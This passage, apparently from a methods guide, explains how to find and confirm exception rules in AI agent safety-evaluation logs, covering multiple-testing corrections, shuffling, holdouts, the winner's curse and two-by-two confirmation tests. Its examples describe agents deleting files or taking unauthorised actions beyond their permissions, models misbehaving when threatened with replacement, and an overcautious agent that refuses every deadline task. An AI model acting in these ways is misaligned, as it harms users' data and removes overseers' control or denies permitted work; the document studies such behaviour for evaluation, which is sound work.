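The average unsafe rate hardly changed, because five answers to each of thousands of prompts are enough to estimate it. But the number of prompts seen to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen had answered safely all five times, 790 (16.0%) produced at least one unsafe answer in the longer experiment. For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) did. Broadwater and Broadwater call these hidden failures.

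Most hidden failures are probably rare events rather than reversals. A prompt with a 2% failure rate passes five attempts in a row 90% of the time, whereas one with an 85% failure rate does so less than once in 10,000. One unsafe answer in 150 counts as a hidden failure, so the measure is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000 at random would find a hidden failure in about 14% of prompts whose answers were all safe. Gemma's 3.8% suggests that the judge wrongly flagged fewer than one safe answer in 1,000, at least for Gemma.

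Repeating every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether the first five answers could show which prompts to test further. Their prediction program, trained on those results and on the wording and meaning of the prompts, ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. In the top tenth for Qwen, 201 of 493 prompts (40.8%) had hidden failures, 2.54 times the average rate. In the top tenth for Gemma, 40 of 561 did (7.1%), 1.87 times the average.

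A much simpler method did nearly as well. Ranking prompts by how closely they resembled the five nearest known failures gave 2.40 times the average rate for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma. Putting the longest prompts first helped for Gemma (1.64) but was worse than random choice for Qwen (0.82). A team with a limited budget could therefore start by repeating tasks that resemble known failures, though the evidence comes from two small models and mostly from one benchmark.

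The 95% interval for Qwen's 2.54 is 2.30 to 2.81, but this is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if prompts with the same intent were independent. In a second test with 313 prompts from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, the top tenth of the ranking had almost five times the average rate of hidden failures when Qwen had a safety instruction. But that result depends on a single prompt, because there were only two hidden failures and one of them was in the top tenth. A random tenth of the prompts would include at least one of the two about 19% of the time.

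Even on AIRBench, 589 of Qwen's 790 hidden failures were outside the top tenth, so Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe.

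## Correcting for the number of rules searched

A search through enough groups will find a few in which every run is unsafe by chance. How strongly the p-value of 27 in a million supports exception B therefore depends on how many other groups could have reached the list in the same way.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose the invented log records twelve features of each run and each feature has five possible values, which makes 60 conditions. A run can have only one value per feature, so each combination takes its conditions from different features.

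| Conditions combined | Choices of features | Choices of values | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| 2 | 66 | 25 | 1,650 |
| 3 | 220 | 125 | 27,500 |
| 4 | 495 | 625 | 309,375 |

A search for rules with up to three conditions has 29,210 candidates, and a search with up to four has 338,585. With no limit on length, Suzuki estimates that a table with m columns has roughly m × 3^(m − 1) possible rules or more. For the 38 columns of the meningitis data, that is more than 10¹⁹.

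If every group had three independent runs with a 3% unsafe rate, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.8 perfect exceptions in the smaller search (29,210 × 0.03³) and about nine in the larger. These averages hold even if the groups overlap. *Discovering Significant Patterns* (Webb, 2007) gives the chance of at least one false rule as 1 − (1 − κ)ⁿ for n independent tests that each have a chance κ of error, which is 55% for the smaller search and 99.99% for the larger. Overlap makes the true figures somewhat lower, because chance exceptions then tend to occur together.

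Groups of three runs are the most likely to reach the search's 80% threshold by chance. In a group of four, all four runs must be unsafe, which happens by chance 0.8 times in a million. A group of five needs four unsafe runs, which happens four times in a million. Raising the minimum group size from three runs to six would reduce the expected number of chance exceptions in the smaller search from 0.8 to at most 0.004. This would be a valid correction, but it would also remove B.

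Repeated runs of the same task make the problem far worse. If each group held the runs of a single task, and 3% of tasks failed on every attempt, the smaller search would produce about 876 perfect exceptions by chance.

More data helps rule out chance only if the minimum number of runs required of a rule rises with it. Haraguchi and Yagiura's *Probabilistic Analyses on the Number of Reliable Rules* considers random tables with 10 or 13 yes/no columns and a randomly assigned label. It counts a rule as good if its conditions hold in at least 10% (or 20%) of the rows with one label and in at most 2% (or 1%, or none) of the others. The tables needed at most several hundred rows for the expected number of good rules to fall below one. Exception A would meet the looser standard, since it covers 11% of the unsafe runs and 0.06% of the safe ones. Exception B would not, since it covers only 1% of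 the unsafe runs. A fixed minimum of three runs stays just as easy to reach by chance however long the log grows.

High support and confidence thresholds cannot replace a statistical test. Hämäläinen and Webb cite a search of a standard forest-cover dataset in which the top 197,183,686 rules were all negative dependencies, meaning their outcomes were less common when the conditions held. The strong rule behind A is also a negative dependency, though a weak one, with a lift of 0.99.

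The confidence level in Suzuki's programs doesn't correct for the number of rules searched either, because it applies to each pair of rules separately. In Suzuki and Kodratoff's restatement, the 1997 program PEDRE requires all five thresholds to hold together with a probability of at least 1 − δ, or 90% for the mushroom data. This allows for estimating five quantities at once, but a pair whose true values fall just short can have up to a 10% chance of passing, and there may be thousands of such pairs.

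### Dividing the threshold

*Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (Hanhijärvi, Puolamäki and Garriga, 2009) points out that testing 1,000 patterns at the usual 5% level will produce about 50 apparent discoveries even if every pattern is due to chance. At that rate, the smaller search would produce about 1,460.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of candidates. With 29,210 candidates, each rule needs a p-value of 0.05 / 29,210 or less, which is about 1.7 in a million. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance that at least one false rule passes, to at most 5%, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The correction needs no assumption about how the tests are related. Multiplying each p-value by the number of candidates and comparing the result with 5% is equivalent.

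| Exception | p-value | Corrected, up to three conditions | Corrected, up to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, counting tasks | 0.26 in a million | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| B | 27 in a million | 0.79 | 1 |
| C, as five independent runs | 0.024 in a million | 0.0007 | 0.008 |
| C, as one task | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |

B fails. C passes easily if the analyst wrongly treats its runs as independent, but fails completely when they are counted as one task. Correcting for the size of the search cannot fix a p-value that was already wrong. The p-value given for A is the larger of its two in the least favourable case, where six of the eight tasks are unsafe. Even then, A passes in the smaller search, but it fails if the program can also try a fourth condition.

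The correction should divide 0.05 by the number of patterns from which the tested ones were selected, but analysts often divide by the number tested. Suppose the search's thresholds leave ten exceptions, and someone tests each at 0.05 / 10. B passes comfortably, but it is among the ten only because all its runs were unsafe. Webb finds this mistake in STUCCO, a program by Bay and Pazzani that first discarded rules with unremarkable frequencies and then adjusted only for the rules it tested.

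The number of candidates searched includes those built from labels that someone tried and dropped. A thirteenth feature with five values adds 8,555 candidates, even if it is left out of the final table. But the analyst doesn't need to count each way of dividing a combination into a strong rule and its added conditions, such as the six ways for three conditions. If the analyst accepts a combination only when it passes all its comparisons, the largest p-value from those comparisons can serve as the p-value for the combination.

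Bonferroni is strict because it adds up each false rule's chance of passing, as if no two could pass together. The Šidák correction instead uses the exact formula for independent tests, but this raises the threshold only from 1.71 to 1.76 in a million.

Holm's method keeps the same guarantee and always accepts at least as many rules. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 / 29,210, the second with 0.05 / 29,209, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The gain is large when most candidates are real, but nearly all candidates in an exception search are false, so Holm's method changes almost nothing. B would pass only after 27,359 other rules had passed.

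### Spending the 5% unevenly

Testing fewer candidate rules is more effective than using a cleverer formula. For example, one claim from the directed search is that the agent asks before deleting files even when it is short of time. This claim fixes one condition, the deadline, and leaves one or two more to choose from the other eleven features, so there are 1,430 candidates. The Bonferroni threshold is then 35 in a million, and B would pass if it were an exception to this claim. A team with fifteen such claims could again have more than 20,000 candidates, and B would then fail.

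The team can keep the undirected search. An analyst can divide the 5% among the candidates in any proportion, as long as they do so before anyone sees the outcomes. With 4% for the claim and 1% for everything else, the threshold for the claim is 28 in a million, and B still just passes.

Another way to divide the budget is by length. Webb (2008), in *Layered Critical Values*, assigns different thresholds to different parts of the search and reports more discoveries with the same strict control over false ones. In the version that Hämäläinen and Webb describe, each length gets an equal share:

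threshold for rules with L conditions = 0.05 / (maximum length × number of combinations with L conditions)

In the search of up to four conditions, pairs get a threshold of 0.05 / (4 × 1,650), or 7.6 in a million. A has a p-value of 0.26 in a million, so it passes after all. But the longest rules face a stricter threshold, which drops from 0.15 to 0.04 in a million. This correction suits a team that expects most real faults to involve few conditions, but it will probably miss a fault that needs four conditions at once.

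### Groups too small to count

Some candidate rules cover so few runs that they could not pass the test whatever the outcomes. In the invented log, the p-value can't be below 3% for a group of one run or below 0.09% for a group of two. The statistician Tarone saw that such groups can't produce a false discovery, so the correction doesn't need to count them.

Hämäläinen and Webb give an example with 20 rows, of which ten meet a rule's condition and four have its outcome. The lowest p-value Fisher's exact test can give for this rule is 0.043, when all four rows with the outcome also meet the condition. This is below 0.05, so the rule can pass if it is the only one tested. With two tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.025, which the rule cannot meet, so the analyst can discard it without checking how many of the four rows meet the condition.

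The threshold depends on how many groups remain, but it also determines which groups can pass. Raising the minimum group size one step at a time resolves this circular dependence. The group counts in this table are invented.

| Minimum runs | Groups of at least that size | Bonferroni threshold | Smallest possible p-value at that size | Can it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,210 | 1.7 in a million | 30,000 in a million | No |
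| 2 | 24,000 | 2.1 in a million | 900 in a million | No |
| 3 | 20,000 | 2.5 in a million | 27 in a million | No |
| 4 | 12,000 | 4.2 in a million | 0.8 in a million | Yes |

The analyst sets the minimum group size at four runs and tests 12,000 groups, each at a significance threshold of 4.2 in a million. LAMP, which Terada and colleagues published in 2013, builds this calculation into the search, so it can look for long combinations of conditions without counting all the tiny groups in the correction.

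This is valid because a group's size depends only on its conditions. Discarding groups after seeing that few of their runs were unsafe would repeat the mistake in STUCCO. When tasks are repeated, group size should be measured in tasks rather than runs, and C is then removed at the first step.

B would pass if at most 1,851 candidates had three or more runs, because 0.05 / 1,851 is just above 27 in a million. That is unlikely if the values are spread evenly. In an even log of 10,000 runs, a group with three conditions would have about 80 runs, and nearly all 29,210 candidates would have at least three. B is most likely to pass when most runs share the same few values and nearly all the unusual combinations occur only once or twice.

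### Controlling the share of false rules

The Benjamini-Hochberg method has a different target, the false discovery rate. It allows some false rules onto the list as long as their expected share stays below a chosen level. The analyst sorts the p-values and finds the last one that satisfies

p-value ≤ rank × level / number of candidates

and accepts that rule and everything above it. At a level of 5%, B has to be at least sixteenth on the list, since 16 × 0.05 / 29,210 is 27.4 in a million. It therefore passes if 15 other rules have p-values at least as small.

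This is reasonable if the other 15 rules are separate discoveries, because one false rule among 16 does little harm. But exception searches produce many versions of the same discovery. Adding one more condition to A gives 50 extensions, such as "deadline, tool error and English", and many of them will have tiny p-values when compared with the average run. Fifteen of these would be enough to bring B onto the list. If B were false, half of the distinct findings would be false, even though B is only 6% of the listed rules.

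The method also assumes that the tests are independent or tend to rise and fall together in certain ways. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence, but for m candidates it divides the level by about ln(m) + 0.58, which is 10.9 here. Rule B would then need 171 other rules at least as strong to pass.

Both this method and Holm's require a complete list of p-values, which a pruning search does not produce. Hämäläinen and Webb therefore recommend using such methods after the search, on a set of candidates chosen in a way that doesn't bias the tests.

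### Shuffling the outcomes

The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for the overlap between groups, but an analyst can measure the effect of that overlap by running the same search on logs that contain no real exceptions.

1. Leave all the conditions in place. Keep the five outcomes of each task together as a block and deal the blocks out to the tasks at random.
2. Run the whole search on the shuffled log and record the smallest p-value it finds.
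3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Accept an exception in the real log only if its p-value is smaller than the smallest one in at least 95% of the shuffled logs.

The groups overlap in the shuffled logs as they do in the real one, so the threshold is no stricter than the overlap requires. If all 29,210 groups had three runs from different tasks and overlapped little, about half of the shuffled logs would contain an exception as extreme as B, so B would fail again.

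Shuffling by task matters most for C. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 tasks are unsafe on all five attempts, and 300 candidate groups each contain a single task. Each shuffle then assigns five unsafe runs to about three of those groups, so C looks ordinary. If the analyst shuffled the 10,000 runs separately, five unsafe runs would almost never land in the same small group, and C would pass the test.

For a condition that varies within a task, such as the model version, the analyst has to shuffle outcomes between versions inside each task, because moving whole blocks keeps each version's outcomes attached to that version.

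A thousand shuffles are enough because the comparison is with the best result of an entire search. Estimating a separate p-value for each rule and applying Bonferroni would take more than 584,000 shuffles, because a p-value from N shuffles can't be smaller than 1 / (N + 1).

Hanhijärvi and colleagues use the shuffled logs in another way. They pool all the patterns that the program reports from the real and randomised data, and a pattern's p-value is the share of the pool that scores at least as high. They then apply Holm's method to only the patterns reported from the real data. They can do this despite Webb's rule about the divisor because the pooled patterns all passed the same selection, so the p-values already allow for it. The guarantee depends on a property that can fail when the number of reported patterns varies, because a random log with few patterns gets a mild correction and may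 still contain an extreme one. The property always holds if the program reports a fixed number of patterns, as Suzuki and Kodratoff's mushroom search did by keeping the best five. With 1,000 shuffles, that search's pool would hold 5,005 patterns, and the top exception would pass if no more than 50 of them, including itself, scored at least as high.

An older method by Megiddo and Srikant, which Webb describes, changes the search instead of the p-values. The analyst tightens the program's settings until fewer than 5% of the random data sets produce any rule, then runs it on the real data with those settings. Raising the minimum from three runs to six, as above, is a crude form of this method.

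All these methods break the link between the outcome and every condition at once, so they can show only that a combination as a whole is related to the outcome. In Webb's example, if tea drinking is related to coffee drinking, then tea drinking combined with wearing any kind of footwear is also related to coffee drinking, and a shuffle will confirm this. No single shuffle can test whether each condition in a longer rule contributes.

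### Improvement over simpler rules

Testing each condition's contribution takes the comparison with simpler rules that A has already passed. Webb calls the gain in confidence a rule's improvement:

improvement = confidence of the rule − highest confidence of any simpler version

A rule is called productive if its improvement is positive. Rule A's improvement is 80 percentage points, because its best simpler version, tool errors alone, has a confidence of 5%.

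Suppose that 20 of A's 40 runs are in English and 18 of those are unsafe. The longer rule "deadline, tool error and English" has a confidence of 90%, so it is productive in this log. Fisher's test compares the English runs with the other 20, of which 16 are unsafe, and gives a p-value of 0.33, so chance could easily explain the apparent improvement.

To combine the test with a correction, the analyst takes the largest p-value from a rule's comparisons with its simpler forms and applies Bonferroni or another correction to it. Extensions of A that add nothing then get large p-values, so they no longer help B pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

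The test can also discard a condition that matters. If all 20 English runs were unsafe but only 14 of the others were, the p-value would be 0.01 even if the runs were independent, far above the threshold of 1.7 in a million. The analyst would report the shorter rule, which is correct but leaves out that the fault is worse in English. For a small group this seems the better mistake, because a developer who tests the shorter rule will see both English and non-English runs and can notice the difference.

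### Holding back part of the log

The holdout method avoids the large divisor. In Webb's version, the analyst splits the data in two, searches one part freely, chooses some rules, and tests only those rules on the other part. The analyst then divides the significance threshold by the number of rules chosen. If the search suggests 20 exceptions, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025, instead of 1.7 in a million.

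The search can use any thresholds, scores or hunches, and the analyst need not count the labels and bins that someone tried and dropped. This holds only while no one has looked at the second part of the logs.

An evaluation log has to be split by task. If the analyst split it by run, three of C's five runs might go into the search half and two into the holdout half. Both holdout runs would be unsafe, giving a p-value of 0.0009 if the runs are treated as independent. The exception would then pass the holdout test even though it rests on one task. For the same reason, all rewordings of a task have to go into the same half. Hanhijärvi and colleagues warn that some data, such as a single network, can't be divided into independent halves.

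On average, a split by task puts four of A's eight tasks in each half. If three of the four in the holdout half are unsafe, and the other tasks also divide evenly, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.0005 against both the other deadline tasks and the other tool-error tasks. Both p-values are below 0.0025, so A passes.

| Method | A's p-value | Multiplied by | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
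| Whole log, up to three conditions | 0.00000026 | 29,210 | 0.008 |
| Whole log, up to four conditions | 0.00000026 | 338,585 | 0.09 |
| Holdout, 20 rules chosen | 0.0005 | 20 | 0.01 |

The two methods are about equally good for the smaller search, but the holdout is clearly better for the larger one because its correction doesn't grow with the number of candidates. However, the holdout's result depends on the split. In about one in seven random splits, the holdout half gets two or fewer of A's tasks. Hämäläinen and Webb mention the extreme case, where a pattern occurs in only one half and the method cannot confirm it. Trying several splits and keeping the best one would be another hidden search.

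B is unlikely to pass if the runs are split into a search half and a test half. If the search requires at least three runs per rule, it finds B only when all three of B's runs are in the search half, which leaves none to test. With a minimum of two, one run may remain, but its p-value of 0.03 is too high once the analyst tests two or more rules. A minimum of one could leave two runs to test, with a p-value of 0.0009, which is low enough to pass if the analyst tests up to 55 rules. But the search half would then contain about 150 unsafe runs, and any that was alone in its group would count as a perfect exception, so B would need luck to be among the 55. C does no better, because its only task is always entirely in one half.

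For a group this small, new runs under the same conditions are a better second sample than half of the old ones.

### Which error to control

Hämäläinen and Webb recommend controlling the family-wise error rate when a false discovery would be intolerable, as with a new medical treatment, or when nearly all the candidates are probably false. They consider the false discovery rate more suitable for exploration. Hanhijärvi and colleagues make much the same distinction, between deciding whether drugs are safe to use and choosing hypotheses for further study.

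An exception search fits both descriptions. Nearly all its candidates are false, which favours the stricter rate. But unlike in the drug example, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because a false exception wastes some reruns while a missed one may leave an agent free to delete someone's files. Suppose it costs $200 to rerun one exception and $100,000 to miss a real one. Rerunning is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the exception is real exceeds 0.2%, assuming the reruns would show whether it is. At those prices, a 5% family-wise error rate is too strict for deciding what to rerun.

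The false discovery rate is easier to adapt to such consequences, because the 5% level is only a convention. If A is the only rule ranked above B, B is added to the list at a level of 40%. A team that has time to rerun a few spurious exceptions might well accept that. If the log contains no real exceptions, however, every reported rule is false and the two error rates are the same, so a level of 40% means a 40% chance of at least one wasted rerun.

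The expected number of chance exceptions can be more useful than either rate. If the smaller search reports four perfect three-run exceptions and chance would produce at most 0.8 on average, most of the four are probably real. If the larger search reports twelve and chance would produce nine on average, perhaps three are real, but we can't tell which. Rerunning all twelve would cost $2,400 in the example above, which is small compared with the harm of missing a real one. Shuffling the logs gives a better estimate of the expected number than the simple multiplication because it uses the real group sizes.

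Some researchers go further and hold that exploration needs no correction at all. They argue that an exploratory search produces ideas, and that correcting it discards good ones to prevent an error the next experiment would reveal anyway. This argument is sound within limits, and the holdout method depends on it, since Webb allows any way of choosing rules in the first half of the data. It also applies to B, which fails nearly every correction in this section but is easy to rerun.

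Skipping the correction and relying on the next experiment to rule out chance exceptions fails if nobody runs that experiment. A busy team may see p-values of a few in a million and report the exceptions as results without rerunning them. Reruns also take time, so the team needs a way to choose which exceptions to test first. A team that skips the correction should at least print the number of candidate rules and the expected number of chance exceptions next to the list.

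A developer who relies on the log alone to announce that a model deletes files under certain conditions, or to delay a release because of them, needs to use the stricter standard, the family-wise error rate. Among the three exceptions, only A meets it. Failing the correction doesn't show that the agent is safe, though. B's corrected p-value of 0.79 means that the search could easily have produced such a group by chance, but the agent may still be unsafe every time B's conditions occur.

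## Confirming an exception with new runs

An evaluator can usually run more tests, whereas a shop cannot rerun last year's purchases to check a surprising pattern. The evaluator therefore needs the log only to find possible exceptions, and can use new runs to test which are real. This also lets the evaluator search the whole log instead of holding out half of it, which matters most for a group as small as exception B.

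### Planning the runs

Before running anything, the team writes down the rule and the pass mark, which is the number of unsafe results that will count as confirmation. The rule has to be precise enough for someone else to write tasks from it. "The task states a deadline" is too vague, because the deadline could be next year or an hour ago. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark that puts agents under graded pressure, has a deadline scale that runs from level 0 (no deadline) to level 10 (deadline already passed), with 14 to 60 days at level 3 and one to eight hours at level 7. If the original tasks all had deadlines a few hours away, the new ones should too.

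The new tasks should be written from scratch, because rewordings of the old ones could carry over whatever quirk caused the failures. It helps if their writer knows the conditions but hasn't read the failed runs. The model version and settings should stay the same. Dubois and colleagues list the details that matter for an agent, including the temperature (how much randomness goes into its answers), the token limit, the tools, the prompts and the surrounding software. If one of these is different in the new runs and the failure doesn't return, nobody can tell whether the exception was spurious or the change removed it.

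Whoever labels the runs should not know which result the team hopes for. Dubois and colleagues recommend this for human raters, along with showing them the runs in random order. For exception A, the deadline in the transcript could reveal the hoped-for result. The team can cut the task's instructions from what the judge sees, leaving in any permission to delete files, or use a program that checks which files have disappeared. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents overstep their permissions in simulated workplaces. A program labelled each run from the state of the simulation, and a language model that could not see those labels also judged the runs. The two agreed on all 250 runs of one experiment.

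Repeated runs of the same task tend to give the same result, so it is best to run many different tasks once each. Suppose 3% of tasks fail on every attempt and the rest never fail. If confirming an exception takes at least four unsafe runs out of 20, a false exception passes 0.3% of the time with 20 different tasks, but 11% of the time with four tasks run five times each, because one failing task produces five unsafe runs.

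### Twenty new tasks for exception B

For exception B, the team writes 20 new tasks and sets the pass mark at four unsafe results. The chance of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities for four to 20 unsafe results.

| True unsafe rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 30% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

If B's conditions make no difference, the exception will almost certainly fail the test. If they raise the unsafe rate to 30%, it has an 89% chance of passing. The chance of passing when an effect is real is the test's power. Lowering the pass mark from four to three would increase the power at 30% to 96%, but a false exception would then pass 2.1% of the time. If a team reruns 20 exceptions that are all false, the chance that at least one passes is about 5% with a pass mark of four and 35% with a pass mark of three. As in a holdout test, the correction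 for multiple testing counts only the exceptions that the team reruns.

The design often misses smaller effects. If B's true rate is 10%, more than three times the average, B will fail the test 87% of the time. With 100 tasks and a pass mark of eight, B would pass 79% of the time if its true rate were 10%, and about 1% of the time if it were 3%. The extra 80 tasks may be worth running when the failure could destroy a customer's only backup.

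Passing shows that B's conditions raise the unsafe rate, but it doesn't show a reversal. Four unsafe tasks out of 20 give an exact 95% interval of 6% to 44%, so most runs under these conditions would still be safe. Showing at the 5% level that the true rate is above 50% requires at least 15 unsafe tasks out of 20. Exception A would have a 93% chance of reaching 15 if its true rate were 85%, but only a 42% chance if it were 70%.

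### Why the rate usually falls

Planning for a true rate of 30% is reasonable even though all three of B's original runs were unsafe. The search selected B because its rate was high, and rates selected this way tend to be too high. Suppose 1,000 groups of three runs each have a true unsafe rate of 30%. In about 27 of them, all three runs will be unsafe by chance. The search will report only those groups, each with an observed rate of 100%. On new tasks, their rate will fall to about 30%, even though the model has not changed.

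This is called the winner's curse. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove for normally distributed estimates that keeping only those above a threshold exaggerates the size of the effect. The exaggeration grows with the noise and the height of the threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. Because a strict correction for the number of rules searched raises the threshold, it makes the surviving rules more likely to be real but their estimated rates less reliable. When the power is 50% or less, the confidence intervals of significant results also contain the true value less often than they should.

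Exception A's rate should drop much less in new runs. If its true rate were 75% and its 40 runs were independent, the search would report it in 30% of logs, and its average rate in those logs would be 83%. That is eight points above the true rate, compared with 70 points for the groups of three.

One remedy is to shrink the estimate before planning. If true effects are spread around zero with standard deviation τ, and the estimate has a standard error of se, then van Zwet and Cator give:

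shrunk effect = observed effect × τ² / (τ² + se²)

When the noise is as large as the typical effect, this halves the estimate. The normal approximation is poor for three runs, but the rough pooling calculation used earlier serves the same purpose and estimated B's rate at 25%. At that rate, the test with 20 tasks has 77% power.

Planning from the unshrunk rate can make a real exception likely to fail confirmation. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes an early trial suggesting that a drug cuts the risk of a bad outcome by 35%. Researchers calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm this. The true reduction is only 8%, so the second trial finds nothing, and people say that the first failed to replicate. Similarly, someone who believed B's 100% might run just two new tasks and require both to be unsafe. A false exception would pass only 0.09%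 of the time, but a real exception with a rate of 30% would pass only 9% of the time.

A lower rate in the new runs is therefore no evidence that the model has improved or that someone wrote the new tasks badly. *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (2019) warns against drawing either kind of conclusion before ruling out selection as the whole explanation. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at internet companies that use one set of experiments both to choose product changes and to estimate their benefits. An evaluator can avoid this problem by estimating the rate from the new runs alone.

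### A confirmed pattern with the wrong cause

If exception A passes, with 30 of 40 new tasks unsafe, this confirms that the agent fails on tasks of this kind, but the cause may be something other than deadlines and tool errors. Perhaps all eight original tasks asked the agent to tidy up old files, while few other tasks in the log gave it anything to delete. If the new tasks also involve tidying up old files, the exception will replicate. The developer might then train the agent to behave safely under deadlines, and it would still delete files when there was no deadline.

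Ying and colleagues found a real case of this kind in agents whose software replaces the history with a summary when a long task outgrows the amount of text the model can handle. In four kinds of task where the summary left out the agent's restrictions, 87% of runs ended in an unauthorised action. If the log had recorded only whether a summary had replaced the history, an analyst would have concluded that summarising was the cause, and new runs with the same software would have seemed to confirm it. But when the summary kept the restrictions, none of 100 new runs ended in an unauthorised action, so the missing restrictions were the cause.

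The 87% figure covers only the four kinds of task with the highest failure rates out of ten. The average for all ten was 62%. Choosing the highest rates could explain some decline in new runs, but it is unlikely to explain a fall to zero.

### The two-by-two test

The team can test whether the deadline and the tool error cause the failure by writing each new task in four versions: with both, with only the deadline, with only the error, and with neither. The versions are otherwise identical. If one involves deleting files, they all do, so file deletion can't explain a difference between them.

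The result to look at is the interaction, which measures how much more the two conditions do together than their separate effects would predict:

interaction = both − deadline only − error only + neither

The unsafe rates in this table are invented to show how four different causes would look.

| Cause | Neither | Deadline only | Error only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline and error together | 5% | 5% | 5% | 70% | +65 points |
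| The error alone | 5% | 5% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Each adds its own effect | 5% | 30% | 30% | 55% | 0 |
| Something else in the tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

In every row, most tasks with both conditions are unsafe, so a simple rerun could confirm the exception in all four cases, but only the first row shows the fault that exception A describes. Even in that row, the fault might occur only in tasks that involve deleting files. To check this, an evaluator could offer a different irreversible action, such as emailing every customer, in half of the new tasks.

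An interaction takes more tasks to measure than a single rate, because it combines the errors of four rates. With 20 tasks in four versions, or 80 runs, the 65-point interaction in the first row has a margin of error of about 26 points, which is small enough to detect a fault as large as A. If the rate with both conditions were only 30%, as it might be for B, the interaction would be 25 points with the same margin, and the team could not rule out zero. Halving the margin would take about 80 tasks. These figures treat the four rates as independent. Calculating the interaction for each task and averaging the results usually gives a somewhat smaller margin, because a task that is risky in one version tends to be risky in the others.

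Ying and colleagues varied whether the agent could still see its restrictions and whether the software made a forbidden action available. They ran each of the four combinations 300 times, using five models and six kinds of task.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions visible | 0% | 9.3% |
| Restrictions omitted | 0% | 55.0% |

The interaction is 45.7 points, but the first column had to be zero because an agent can't take a forbidden action that doesn't exist. The informative comparison is therefore between 9.3% and 55.0%. That difference is still large, and it held up on new material. Before testing ten further kinds of task, the team decided that each would count as confirming the exception if the rate of unauthorised actions was at least 40% and at least three of the five models failed. Eight of the ten met both conditions. The overall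 rate was 62%, close to the 61% in the matching part of the first experiment. The researchers had built the combination to test a hypothesis rather than picking it from thousands of candidates, so there was little reason for the rate to fall.

All four versions need new runs. If the team compared new runs without a deadline to A's original 85%, some of the drop would come from the winner's curse. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trap in research on misbehaving models. Researchers adjust a scenario that threatens a model with replacement until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. They may conclude that the threat caused the misbehaviour, but they should expect some decline whatever they remove, because they tuned the scenario to that exact combination. Järviniemi and colleagues also had to adjust their scenarios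 to see any misbehaviour, but they judged each adjustment by its effect on randomly chosen combinations.

They recommend measuring effects in odds, the ratio of unsafe to safe runs, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than one from 50% to 54%. Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose the unsafe rates are 1% with neither condition, 5% with a deadline, 10% with an error and 37% with both. The interaction is 23 percentage points, but in odds it is practically zero, since the deadline multiplies the odds by about five with or without the error. Percentage points show how many extra failures to expect, while odds are better for testing whether the combination has an effect beyond those of the separate conditions. For a reversal as sharp as A, both scales give the same answer.

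### Finding the cause by removing parts

A two-by-two test needs two suspected factors. If the team has a failing task but doesn't know which of its many parts matter, it can look for them by removing parts and running the model again.

*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that answer questions using documents retrieved from a database. Its program looks for rules such as "whenever these two documents are present, the answer has this property". It starts with all the documents and removes them step by step. If the property disappears for some set of documents, no smaller set within it can give a valid rule, so the program skips all those smaller sets. This is similar to the pruning in a log search, but the program creates the combinations it needs instead of relying on those already in the log, so it doesn't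 need a minimum support.

The number of combinations still doubles with each document. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations, and finding one type of rule took about 250 to 500 model calls in tests. Fifty documents have about a thousand million million. In a case study with 50 documents, Rorseth and colleagues therefore removed them in groups:

1. Run the model with all 50 documents and check that the unwanted output appears.
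2. Split them into two groups of 25 and try the combinations. Here the output needed both groups.
3. Split each group again, which gives four groups and at most 16 combinations. The output needed only the first and the fourth, so discard the other two.
4. Keep splitting the remaining groups until they contain single documents.

After at most 78 model calls, this traced the output to a combination of two documents. Neither produced it alone, so testing the documents one at a time would have found nothing.

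The same method could work on a task from exception A, with the sentences of the instruction, the files and the error message as the parts. However, the program accepts a rule only if it holds whatever other parts are present, so it misses a pair whose effect a third part cancels. It also requires the predicted output in every run. If the agent is unsafe in 85% of runs, a correct rule that takes four combinations to check would pass only 52% of the time with one run per combination. Taking the majority of five runs for each combination raises this to 90%. Rorseth and colleagues found that taking more samples hardly changed their results, but they were testing factual questions, where answers are probably steadier than an agent's actions.

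An intervention also explains the behaviour only on the task it starts from. The parts it identifies suggest a new hypothesis about A, which the team can test on other tasks with a two-by-two design.

### After the test

A report on a confirmed exception should give its exact conditions, the model version and settings, the pass mark, and the rate and interval from the new runs. For example, if the agent in A took an irreversible action without asking in 28 of 40 new tasks, the report would give a rate of 70%, with an exact 95% interval of 53% to 83%. The original runs should be listed separately. If six of B's 20 new tasks are unsafe, its estimated rate is 30%. Adding the three original runs, which the search chose because they were unsafe, would inflate that to 39% (9 of 23). At 30%, B would no longer be an exception rule in the strict sense, since most of its runs would be safe, but the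 tenfold increase in the unsafe rate would still be worth reporting.

The developer can then add the new tasks to its regression tests, which check each new version of the agent for old faults. It makes sense to keep all four versions of each task, because an agent that refuses every task with a deadline would pass the versions that used to fail. Only the other versions would show that the fix had made the agent useless for tasks with deadlines.

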